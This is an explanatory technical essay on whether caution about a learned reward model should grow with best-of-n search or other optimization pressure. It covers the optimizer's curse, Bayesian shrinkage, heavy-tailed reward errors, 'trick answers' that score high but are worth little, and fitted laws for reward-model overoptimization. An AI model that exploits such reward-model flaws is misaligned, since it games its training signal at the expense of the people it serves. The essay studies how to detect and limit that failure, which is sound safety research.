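# Should caution about a learned reward grow with the amount of search applied at deployment?

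## What is a safety margin on a learned reward, and how is search strength measured?

Many AI systems produce several options, score each one and output the one that scores highest. The score often comes from a *learned reward*, a function that developers fit to data because they cannot directly measure what they want. A chatbot's reward model, for instance, learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Its scores are only roughly right, so some bad answers score well, and a system that searches through more answers finds more of these bad ones. Developers can allow for this with a *safety margin*, such as a deduction for answers whose score looks unreliable. It is not obvious whether that margin should grow as the system searches harder.

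Suppose a team runs its chatbot with best-of-16 sampling. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The team tries several sizes of deduction for answers whose scores seem uncertain, and keeps the size that human raters like best. Later, computing gets cheaper and someone changes 16 to 1,024 but leaves the reward model and the deduction the same. The top answer of 16 is on average at about the 94th percentile of everything the language model might write, as ranked by the reward model. With 1,024 answers, the average rises to about the 99.9th percentile, and the team never checked its deduction that far up the tail.

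Sample counts of about this size are used in practice. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* mentions that a best-of-64 version of WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, beat a version trained by reinforcement learning. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) selected from as many as 512 answers.

### The learned reward and what it stands in for

Here, r̂ (r-hat) is the learned reward and r* is the *true reward*, the quantity the developers actually want. The true reward might be whether a proof is correct, or whether an informed user would find an answer helpful. The system cannot observe r* when it chooses an output. The *reference policy* is the distribution of outputs before any selection. For a chatbot, this is the language model's own distribution of answers to a prompt.

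*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures the quality of a learned reward by its mean squared error on outputs from the reference policy. This is a natural choice because developers can collect such outputs and train on them. But the average error can be small even when the error on a few rare outputs is huge, and a search for high scores tends to return rare outputs.

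The general name for this problem is Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a pattern seen in data tends to break down once people use it to control things. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe four mechanisms behind it. In the extremal mechanism, optimization pushes a system out of the range where the score and the goal go together, and this may not show under weaker optimization. If that happens here, the team can learn very little about n = 1,024 from its tests at n = 16.

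r* may not exist as a number. Reward models mostly learn from comparisons, and Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that comparisons may supply only an ordering. They prefer to measure how often one output beats another. Best-of-n uses only the ordering of the scores, so much of its mathematics still applies under this measure.

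### Penalties, caps and thresholds

Safety margins come in three main forms. A *penalty* lowers the score of each option according to how uncertain that score is. The system then picks the option with the highest value of

r̂(y) − λ·u(y)

where u(y) is an estimate of the uncertainty about option y, and λ, the *penalty weight*, sets how much the uncertainty counts. Yu and colleagues get their estimate from a second network. They train it to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and they treat a large error on a new answer as a sign that the answer is unusual. If λ·u is big enough to cover the real error, the penalized score is a lower confidence bound, meaning that the true reward is probably at least that high. The term for choosing by a cautious estimate of this kind, instead of by the best guess, is *pessimism*.

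A *cap* limits how far the selected outputs can depart from the reference policy. The designer either maximizes the expected learned reward with a limit on the distance between the two distributions, or maximizes that reward minus β times the distance. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) sets out both versions for the KL divergence, a standard measure of this distance. Both solutions multiply each output's reference probability by an exponential of its reward. Quantilizers apply a cruder cap by picking at random from the top fraction of the reference policy's outputs.

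Best-of-n has a built-in cap, because it can only return one of the n answers it draws. Huang and colleagues observe that raising n therefore finds better answers but lets the choice move further from typical ones. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives, under some strong approximations, which β a given n corresponds to, with more samples corresponding to a smaller β. Changing n from 16 to 1,024 in the chatbot example therefore loosened one of its margins.

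Yu and colleagues object that caps treat all unusual answers alike, including the good ones. A penalty can distinguish good unusual answers from bad ones, but only as well as its uncertainty estimate does.

A *threshold* makes the system abstain, or fall back on something safe, when no option scores high enough. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds abstention to text generation as an extra action, which stops the answer and triggers a refusal or a handover. The action earns a fixed reward, which the designer adjusts to get more or fewer abstentions. Thresholds can also cause unnecessary fallbacks. *Lost in the Fallback* (2026) tests models that choose from a list of options that includes a fallback. In one setting, a tuned threshold raised the rate of correct fallbacks from 22.6% to 75.6%, but it also raised the rate of unnecessary fallbacks from 1.4% to 20.6%.

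### Subtracting the same amount from every option

If a cautious designer subtracts 2 points from every score, the highest-scoring option stays the same, so the system behaves as before. This holds for any constant c, because r̂(a) − c is greater than r̂(b) − c exactly when r̂(a) is greater than r̂(b).

A uniform deduction c matters only when the system can also choose a fallback that is exempt from it. If the fallback is worth f, the system acts when its top score minus c is above f, so the deduction in effect sets a threshold of f + c for the top score.

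A penalty changes the choice between options only where their uncertainties differ. Suppose answer A scores 9 with an uncertainty of 3, and answer B scores 8 with an uncertainty of 0.5. A wins by 8.4 to 7.9 when λ = 0.2, but B wins by 7.75 to 7.5 when λ = 0.5. The switch comes at λ = 0.4, which is the gap in score (1) divided by the gap in uncertainty (2.5). If both answers had an uncertainty of 3, A would win at every value of λ. Raising λ in response to a larger n may therefore achieve nothing if the uncertainty estimate is much the same for every candidate.

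Using a threshold also requires scores to be comparable across prompts, whereas ranking answers to a single prompt does not. Many reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. As *Helping or Herding?* (2023) explains, adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the fit unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A raw score of 3 might therefore be excellent for one question and poor for another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) accordingly calls for a separate calibration step before such scores are used as a safety gate. Penalties have a milder problem with units, since they subtract λ times the uncertainty from a score measured on a different scale. Yu and colleagues standardize both the scores and the uncertainties before combining them.

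### Measuring search strength

*Search strength* is how hard a system optimizes the learned reward when it runs. For best-of-n, the obvious measure is n. Other kinds of search have no n, so researchers also measure how far selection moves the outputs from the reference policy. For best-of-n, this distance can be calculated exactly if the scores are continuous and never tie.

Each output has a rank t between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference policy's outputs that score below it. The rank of a single draw is uniform, with density 1. The best of n draws has a rank below t only if all n draws do, which has probability tⁿ. Differentiating gives the density n·tⁿ⁻¹. Because the density before selection was 1, this is also the *density ratio*, which is how many times more likely selection makes an output of rank t. Three measures of search strength follow from this ratio.

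- The largest density ratio is n, which applies at the very top rank.
- The *KL divergence* is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the selected outputs. This is ∫₀¹ n·tⁿ⁻¹ log(n·tⁿ⁻¹) dt. The integral splits into log n plus (n−1) times the average of log t, and that average is −1/n. So KL = log n − (n−1)/n.
- *Coverage* is the average of the density ratio itself over the selected outputs: ∫₀¹ (n·tⁿ⁻¹)² dt = n²/(2n−1). For large n this is close to n/2.

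Mroueh gives the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n as (n−1)²/(2n−1), which is coverage minus one. Huang and colleagues define chi-squared with an extra factor of one half. The KL figures below use natural logarithms, so they are in nats.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Coverage | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.29 | 4 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 8.26 | 16 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 512 | 1,024 |
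| 60,000 | 10.0 | 30,000 | 60,000 |

The last row shows the largest n that Gao, Schulman and Hilton tried in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). OpenAI notes that restricting a system to a subset of its usual outputs gives a KL divergence, in nats, of minus the natural log of that subset's probability. Best-of-16 is comparable to restricting the system to about one output in 6, and best-of-1,024 to about one in 377.

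Between n = 16 and n = 1,024, the KL divergence roughly triples, while coverage grows 62-fold. Huang and colleagues use coverage because it limits the error that selection can introduce. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on selected outputs is at most the square root of coverage times the root-mean-square error on reference outputs. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the root-mean-square error is 0.1. At n = 16, the average error after selection cannot exceed 0.29. At n = 1,024, the bound is 2.26, which guarantees nothing, since the error cannot exceed 1 on this scale. These are worst-case bounds, and the actual error may be much smaller. Still, a margin proportional to the bound would need to grow almost eightfold, compared with about threefold for a margin proportional to KL.

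Real outputs repeat, particularly short ones. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that log n − (n−1)/n is in general only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Their simplest example has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large n becomes, because selection can at most return the better output every time. The formula is accurate when n draws are unlikely to contain the same output twice. The limit of n on the density ratio holds even when outputs repeat, because an output's chance of being selected cannot exceed its chance of appearing among the n draws.

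Some systems select repeatedly while producing one output. In blockwise best-of-n, the model writes n versions of the next stretch of text, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL divergence is then at most the figure for a single selection times the expected number of blocks. With n = 4 and ten blocks, this bound is 6.4 nats, which is more than the KL divergence for best-of-1,024, although the system has generated only as much text as four full answers. KL adds across blocks, but coverage multiplies, and with continuous scores coverage reaches about 3,900, compared with 512 for best-of-1,024. A team that tracks only n would miss this, so search strength also has to include *depth*, the number of successive selections.

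For a planner, the corresponding number is the *planning horizon*, the number of future steps it considers before acting. With four possible actions at each step, a planner that looks five steps ahead has 4⁵ = 1,024 plans to compare. These plans are not independent draws from a reference policy, so the best-of-n formulas do not apply directly. A language model can also use its compute on one much longer answer, which Sriraman and Block call serial scaling, and n does not measure this. KL is also not enough for every comparison, because different optimizers can use very different amounts of it for the same gain in reward.

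### What it would mean for the margin to grow

The question comes out differently for each kind of margin.

With a penalty, the question is whether λ should rise when n or the horizon does. If harder search turns up stranger high-scoring candidates, the deduction λ·u will be larger for them even if λ stays fixed. Someone who says that caution should grow with search may only want this larger deduction.

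If the margin is a cap on departure from the base model, the question is whether that cap should stay fixed, tighten or loosen as search increases. In plain best-of-n, it loosens automatically as more answers are drawn. Sriraman and Block avoid this by drawing N answers and choosing at random from the top 1/M of them, which keeps the density ratio at or below M however large N gets.

If the safety margin is a threshold score, the question is whether the threshold should rise with the amount of search, since a fixed threshold becomes easier to clear as search increases. If 1% of the answers to a prompt score above it, best-of-16 clears it about 15% of the time and best-of-1,024 almost always does. The fallback would then almost never be used, even though nobody had changed its settings.

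A designer could enlarge the penalty, or raise the bar, as search grows. It might instead be enough to keep the penalty fixed and cap the departure from trusted behaviour. More ambitiously, the designer could correct the estimate itself, so that r̂ already discounts high scores by the right amount and needs no extra margin at any n.

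## How much does selection alone inflate the winning score, and would a correct Bayesian need any extra margin?

Suppose a reward model scores three answers that are all worth exactly zero. Each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the scores are right on average. The highest score still averages 0.85, because the answer that gets it usually has a positive error. James Smith and Robert Winkler gave this example in a 2006 article on decision analysis and named the effect the *optimizer's curse*. They call the average gap between the winner's estimated and true values the *expected disappointment*. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduce their figures for larger sets, which are 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

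This can happen even when the options have real value. Ben-Haim gives a short proof that compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The best option's overestimate averages zero because which option is best does not depend on the errors, so the chosen option's overestimate must average zero or more.

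The effect shrinks when the options differ a lot in true value, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They considered three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. At Δ = 2, the best option has the highest estimate 92% of the time. Smith and Winkler (2006) reported an expected disappointment of 0.05 in this case, which they later corrected to 0.21 (2007). They also corrected the figure at Δ = 1 from 0.22 to 0.54.

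Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the naive estimate of what an optimizer's decisions will yield is too high, even if the decisions are good. If all the errors have the same normal distribution, the top-scoring answer is still the best pick. The inflation changes what a system should do only when it can choose a fallback instead, when some scores are less reliable than others, or when a very high score is itself a bad sign.

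### How the inflation grows with n

Let each of n errors be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and write M for the largest. For any positive number t,

exp(t·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(t·M)] ≤ n·exp(t²σ²/2).

The first inequality is Jensen's. The second replaces the largest of the n exponentials with their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (log n)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log n)/σ, where it equals

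σ√(2 log n).

This bound holds whether or not the errors are independent. When they are independent and n is large, the average inflation is close to the bound. At n = 16 the bound is 2.35σ and the exact average is 1.77σ. At n = 1,024 they are 3.72σ and 3.25σ, so a 64-fold increase in search less than doubles the inflation.

A designer who wants a guarantee, and not just an average, can use a union bound. The probability that a given error exceeds m is at most exp(−m²/2σ²), so the probability that any of n errors does is at most n times that. Setting this to a tolerated failure rate δ gives a margin of

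m = σ√(2 log(n/δ)).

With δ = 5%, the margin is 3.40σ for 16 answers and 4.46σ for 1,024. If the answers differ in reliability, so that answer i has its own σᵢ, the margin becomes a penalty of λσᵢ, where λ = √(2 log(n/δ)) rises from 3.40 to 4.46 over the same range. This supports a penalty weight that grows with search, because as n grows, each lower bound has to be more cautious to keep all n valid at once.

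The inflation is smaller when candidates share errors. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. At least one estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time if they always coincide, in which case the expected disappointment is zero. For normal errors with the same positive correlation ρ between every pair, the inflation is √(1−ρ) times what it would be with independent errors.

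### Why a correct Bayesian can ignore n

The strongest objection to scaling the margin with search is that a correct estimate already allows for selection. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to rank the options by their *posterior means*. The analyst starts with a *prior*, the distribution of true values expected before any option is scored, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with each score. The posterior mean is the average true value of options with that score.

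Suppose each score is the sum of a true value and an error, which are independent and both standard normal. Half the variance in the scores then comes from real differences in quality, so the posterior mean of the true value is half the score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 16 scores averages about 2.5, and the winning answer has an average true value of 1.25. The highest of 1,024 averages about 4.6, and the winner's true value averages 2.3. The average discount grows from 1.25 to 2.3, but halving the score is the correct adjustment regardless of the number of answers.

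This works because the system chooses using only the scores. Once all n scores are known, the expected true value of each answer is half its own score, and learning which answer had the highest score adds no information. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler, who describe the issue as one of "proper conditioning". The raw estimates are unbiased given the true values, but the decision maker knows only the estimates.

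A cautious designer may want an extra margin against bad outcomes, but in this example that margin does not depend on n. The true value of an answer has a standard deviation of 0.71 around its posterior mean, whatever the score. To get a value that the winner has a 95% chance of exceeding, the designer subtracts 1.16 from its posterior mean, whether n is 16 or 1,024.

The threshold for using a fallback can also stay fixed as search grows. If a safe fallback is worth 2, the system should act when half the score exceeds 2, which means a score above 4. The top score exceeds 4 about 4% of the time with 16 answers and about 91% of the time with 1,024. The fallback becomes rare because a larger search more often finds answers worth more than 2.

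The union bound is much more pessimistic here. It puts the average winner's value at −0.9 for n = 16 and 0.1 for n = 1,024, when the true figures are 1.25 and 2.3. But it needs no prior. If all 1,024 answers are worthless, halving the score overestimates the winner's value by 1.6 points, while the union bound still holds. Whether to use a margin that grows with n therefore depends partly on how far to trust the prior.

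With a correct posterior, more search also cannot lower the expected true reward. The expected true reward of the chosen answer equals the expected value of the highest posterior mean, and adding candidates never lowers a maximum. Overoptimization, where extra search lowers the true reward, can only occur if the system ranks answers by something other than their correct posterior means.

Whether selection requires an adjustment depends on whether the scores belong to different candidates or to the same one. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026), a study of randomized product tests at Meta, proves that no adjustment for selection is necessary when the true effects and the data come jointly from the assumed distributions, as when each test concerns a different product change. A team that tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the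 tests that look good does need an adjustment. The same problem arises for a chatbot when a noisy AI judge scores one answer 16 times and the system records only the best score. Halving that score overstates the answer's value by 0.88 on average, and by 1.62 with 1,024 scorings. The system should use all the scores or account for how many it discarded.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

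Smith and Winkler's guarantee holds on average under the analyst's own model. A wrong prior gives a posterior that looks just as coherent but is wrong about the world. Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy on practical grounds, asking where the analyst would get the distributions it requires.

The table shows what happens to the winner when a designer keeps using the halving rule but its assumptions no longer hold. In the last row, the designer averages four reward models, each with an error of standard deviation 1, and assumes their errors are independent, which would justify keeping 80% of the average score. But all four models make the same errors, so the right figure is still 50%.

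| What is actually true | Estimated value, n = 16 | True value, n = 16 | Estimated value, n = 1,024 | True value, n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions are right | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| True values vary half as much | 0.99 | 0.39 | 1.82 | 0.73 |
| Errors are twice as large | 1.97 | 0.79 | 3.63 | 1.45 |
| Four reward models share their errors | 2.00 | 1.25 | 3.67 | 2.30 |

In each of the three faulty cases, the overestimate grows by a factor of about 1.8 between n = 16 and n = 1,024. A designer could offset it with a margin that grows with n, but correcting the multiplier, for instance from 0.5 to 0.2 in the second and third cases, removes the error at every n.

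The scores alone don't determine the right multiplier, because a variance of 2 might be one part quality and one part error, or almost all error. If the size of the error is known, the scores are enough. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, which deals with genetic studies, gives Tweedie's formula for this case. For normal errors with standard deviation 1, the posterior mean of quality given a score z is z plus the slope of the logarithm of the density of scores at z. In the example above, that slope is −z/2, so the posterior mean is again half the score. The formula depends on the distribution of scores but not on the number of candidates. It is least reliable in the extreme tail, where there are few scores from which to estimate the slope.

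The error may also depend on the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models the two as normal, where the true value has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is c. When a is larger than b, the expected true value among options scoring above a high threshold m approaches m(a+c)/(a+b+2c), so it keeps rising as the threshold rises. Yet the correlation between score and true value among these options falls towards zero. A team that looked only at that correlation might stop searching when more search would still raise the expected true value.

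When true values and errors are both normally distributed, the expected true value is a linear function of the score. A team can therefore measure the slope on ordinary outputs and use it at n = 1,024. This no longer works if the errors are not normally distributed.

### Why the tails decide the matter

In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study how heavy tails affect a learned reward that is the sum of true reward and an error. They examine what happens when a system picks at random among outputs whose learned reward exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit.

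- The average true reward falls back to its level before any selection if error and true reward are independent, the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense (subexponential), and the true reward has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error.
- The average true reward rises without limit if error and true reward are independent, the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, and the true reward has a finite mean but no upper bound.

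In the first outcome, called catastrophic Goodhart, the learned reward goes to infinity with no gain in true utility. This happens because when the sum of two independent quantities is enormous and only one of them is prone to extremes, that one almost certainly accounts for the sum's size.

In the running example, best-of-n gets worse with more search if the true values stay standard normal but the errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. The tail probability of that distribution falls only with the inverse cube of the distance from zero. With 16 answers, a typical winning score is about 3, and answers with that score have an average true value of about 1.0. With 1,024 answers, a typical winning score is about 12, but the average true value at that score is only about 0.3. A Bayesian with the right error model would therefore prefer an answer scoring 3 to one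 scoring 12.

A heavy-tailed error can undo the gains from selection even when it is tiny on average. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) take a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1 and add a power-law error whose standard deviation is 1/256 that of the true value. The correlation between score and true value is above 0.99999. As selection tightens, the true value of what is selected first rises, then drops sharply to where it would be with no selection. They suggest that in similar settings with a correlation of 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% could be counterproductive. For normally distributed errors, they find only a very weak version of the problem.

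Heavy tails also undermine caps on KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Their construction raises the total probability of outputs scoring above a very high level t to about 1/t. With the t-distributed errors above and t = 1,000, this adds about 1.5 to the average reward at a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats, compared with 1.84 nats for best-of-16. It also makes those outputs nearly a million times more likely, so a cap on the density ratio would rule out this policy. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy.

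Kwa and colleagues tested whether rewards are heavy-tailed in two open reward models, using 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts generated by a Llama model. The rewards looked roughly normal on the generated texts, and one model's results on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those models, but not against overoptimization, which Gao and colleagues had already observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that overoptimization occurs because the assumption of independence fails.

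### Noise and unfamiliar regions

Two mechanisms from Demski and Garrabrant's list apply here. In *regressional* Goodhart, a high score is partly luck, so the winner is worth less than its score, but the relation between score and value stays the same as search increases. The halving rule fully corrects for this. In *extremal* Goodhart, harder search breaks that relation. A reward model's error on a given answer is usually fixed rather than redrawn each time the answer is scored, so it can be systematically large for one unusual kind of answer.

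Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a trick answer, which the reward model scores at about 10 but whose true value is −5. All other answers follow the normal example. With 16 draws, a trick answer appears 1.6% of the time, and the winner's average true value drops only from 1.25 to 1.15. With 1,024 draws, a trick answer appears and wins 64% of the time, and the average falls from 2.3 to −2.4. The halving rule would still put each trick answer's value at about 5. A check of the rule against 200 labelled answers would have an 82% chance of including no trick answers.

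A better posterior could handle this. Under the normal model, a score of 10 is so improbable that a designer who gave trick answers a prior probability of just one in a million would conclude that an answer with that score was almost certainly a trick. But the designer would have to think of trick answers and have some idea of what they score and what they are worth. If tricks scored 5 instead of 10, even a designer who knew their correct frequency of one in 1,000 would consider an answer with that score about equally likely to be a trick or honest.

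Dependence between the error and the true reward can cause trouble even when the tails are light. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 for answers whose true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero for all others, so it averages zero at every level of true reward. But the highest scores come almost entirely from the middling answers, because only their scores can be far too high, so the true reward of the winners cannot keep rising.

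When the error is also heavy-tailed, the damage has no limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has the same mean and variance at every level of quality, but a thicker tail for worse options. As selection tightens, the expected true value goes to minus infinity. A team that checked only the mean and variance of the error, even separately for good and bad answers, would not detect the problem.

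### What recent corrections gain and cost

Statisticians call this problem the *winner's curse*, and their corrections often work well when the model suits the data. *Meta-analysis with a single study* (2025) simulates clinical trials and examines those that reach statistical significance. The usual estimates overstate the true effect by 0.21 on average, and their 95% intervals contain it 90% of the time. Bayesian estimates have an average bias of −0.01, and their 95% intervals contain the true effect 95% of the time. Their typical error is 0.29, compared with 0.42 for the usual estimates.

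Mudd and colleagues worry that ordinary shrinkage reduces the estimates for real breakthroughs too much, so their discount fades away for extreme results. This is sensible in settings like product tests, where averaging over many users makes the errors close to normal, while a few changes may have unusually large effects. The next table compares their formula, with both variance settings at 1, to the two rules from the running example.

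| Assumption | Estimated value at a score of 3 | Estimated value at a score of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True values and errors both normal | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Extreme true values are plausible, errors normal (Mudd and colleagues) | 2.1 | 9.6 |
| True values normal, errors heavy-tailed | 1.0 | 0.4 |

All three are Bayesian corrections for selection, but they give completely different results for a score of 10. A discount that fades away at extreme scores would be dangerous for a reward model under heavy search, because such scores are often a sign of a flaw. The 2025 version of the same paper says that a well-motivated prior is often enough to overcome the winner's curse, but that checking the prior's calibration is vital.

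Corrections can also do harm by adding variance. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares methods on seven criteria, including bias, mean squared error and *regret* (the value lost by not choosing the truly best option), and finds that no method wins on all of them. Correction helps when the options are nearly tied, although an aggressive correction can overshoot and raise the mean squared error. If one option is clearly better, the uncorrected estimate is usually best. In a choice between a new option and a trusted default, a correction can make the estimate so noisy that the experimenter can no longer tell whether switching is worthwhile.

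Sample splitting removes the bias in the winner's estimated value but makes the choice of winner less reliable, because the experimenter picks the winner with half the data and estimates its value with the other half. If two options differ by half a standard deviation and each has 50 observations, the regret formula of Berman and colleagues gives a 0.6% chance of picking the wrong one with the full data and 3.9% with half. A developer who held back half of the human comparisons to check a reward model's winners would likewise get a less biased forecast but a worse reward model to choose with.

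This drawback can be avoided. In *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) calculate the leading part of the bias analytically and subtract it, and they prove that this does not increase variability. In one test, they use the corrected estimate to choose a 40-asset portfolio's safety margin against errors in the estimated distribution of returns. With 100 observations, the corrected estimate identifies the best margin, while the raw estimate is too optimistic at every margin and five-fold cross-validation is too pessimistic. The calculation requires a known cost function and data from the distribution in which the decision will apply. A developer using a reward model has neither for the rare answers that a large search returns.

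## What happened when best-of-n and reinforcement learning were pushed against reward models?

To find out how much search makes a reward model unreliable, researchers need a very large number of human judgments of the answers it scores highest. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The team set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then optimize answers against a proxy and measure the effect on the gold score, which served as the true reward.

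With both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This happens before deployment, but developers face the same decision about how far to optimize.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Gold scores on single questions are erratic like this, and they rise and then fall smoothly only when averaged over many questions.

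### The two fitted laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let R be the average gold score, measured from the starting model's average in standard deviations. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early gains and β determines how quickly losses overtake them. Both depend on the optimization method and the reward model. The second formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, because its slope is infinite there.

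Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several, so a good fit to the same data would be weak evidence. For best-of-n, they chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula predicted the new gold scores well, which is stronger evidence.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the gold score is α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score instead of its location.) The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls more gently, with its gain reaching zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its own peak.

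### What moved the peak

Larger proxies withstood more optimization. For best-of-n, both coefficients, α and β, changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxies grew.

More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, all of them improved with more data. Training on the same data four times left the gold score unchanged, while using four times as much data raised it substantially. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on.

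The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. But both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

Gao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the reward during reinforcement learning in proportion to the KL divergence. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. A larger penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, so in this experiment it acted much like stopping earlier. They warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

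### What the best-of-n law implies for a margin

Suppose the proxy score follows a formula of the same form, with coefficients α′ and β′. The gap between the proxy score and the gold score is then

(α′ − α)d + (β − β′)d².

For large n, d² is close to log n − 1, so the gap grows faster than the square root of log n but no faster than log n. Gao and colleagues attribute the linear term to ordinary noise in the proxy (regressional Goodhart), and the gold score's β mostly to answers unlike the proxy's training data (extremal Goodhart).

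The paper plots the coefficients but does not list their values, so the numbers here are illustrative. If the gold score has α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, and the proxy score has α′ = 0.8 and β′ = 0.03, the gap is 0.2d + 0.12d².

| n | d | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.03 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 147 (peak) | 2.00 | 1.48 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 1,024 | 2.44 | 1.77 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
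| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.23 | 0.40 | 1.83 |

Increasing best-of-n from 16 samples to 1,024 raises the proxy score by 0.74 but the gold score by only 0.03. The gap between the two scores grows 2.4-fold, while KL divergence grows 3.2-fold and its square root, d, grows 1.8-fold.

If a team subtracts a margin from the learned reward to forecast how good its answers will be, the margin has to grow with n. A team that measured a gap of 0.49 between the learned reward and the gold score at n = 16, and still subtracted 0.49 at n = 60,000, would expect a gold score of 1.74 and get 0.40. It would wrongly prefer the search to a fallback with a gold score of 1. But a larger margin cannot prevent the fall in quality, because subtracting the same amount from every candidate's score doesn't change which one is selected.

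To prevent the fall, the team needs to cap the number of samples. In the example, the best cap is d = 2, or about 147 samples. Only a better reward model would change this cap, however cheap computing becomes.

Multiplying the proxy score by a fixed factor would not predict the gold score either. The gold score is 52% of the proxy score at n = 16 but only 18% at n = 60,000, so the halving rule from the previous section would give an estimate that is about right at first and far too high later. As Gao and colleagues point out, the fall shows that the proxy's errors were not just independent, normally distributed noise.

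These calculations are least reliable for the proxy score, because Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for it. A straight line in d fitted poorly, and their fits systematically underestimated the proxy score when extrapolated to higher KL divergence. A margin calculated from such an extrapolation would probably be too small.

Besides a rise followed by a fall in the gold score, selection at deployment can produce steady improvement, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery, according to an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues described in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). A team therefore needs to measure its own curve before relying on a formula for the peak.

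### Why one schedule cannot serve both optimizers

Gao and colleagues' results show that no single function of KL divergence can set the margin for every optimizer. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Best-of-n stays close to the starting model, and its KL divergence grows only with log n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model that the previous step produced, and KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

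Some of this movement has nothing to do with reward. Training might change a model's phrasing without affecting either the proxy or the gold score, and this would still add to the KL divergence. But a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

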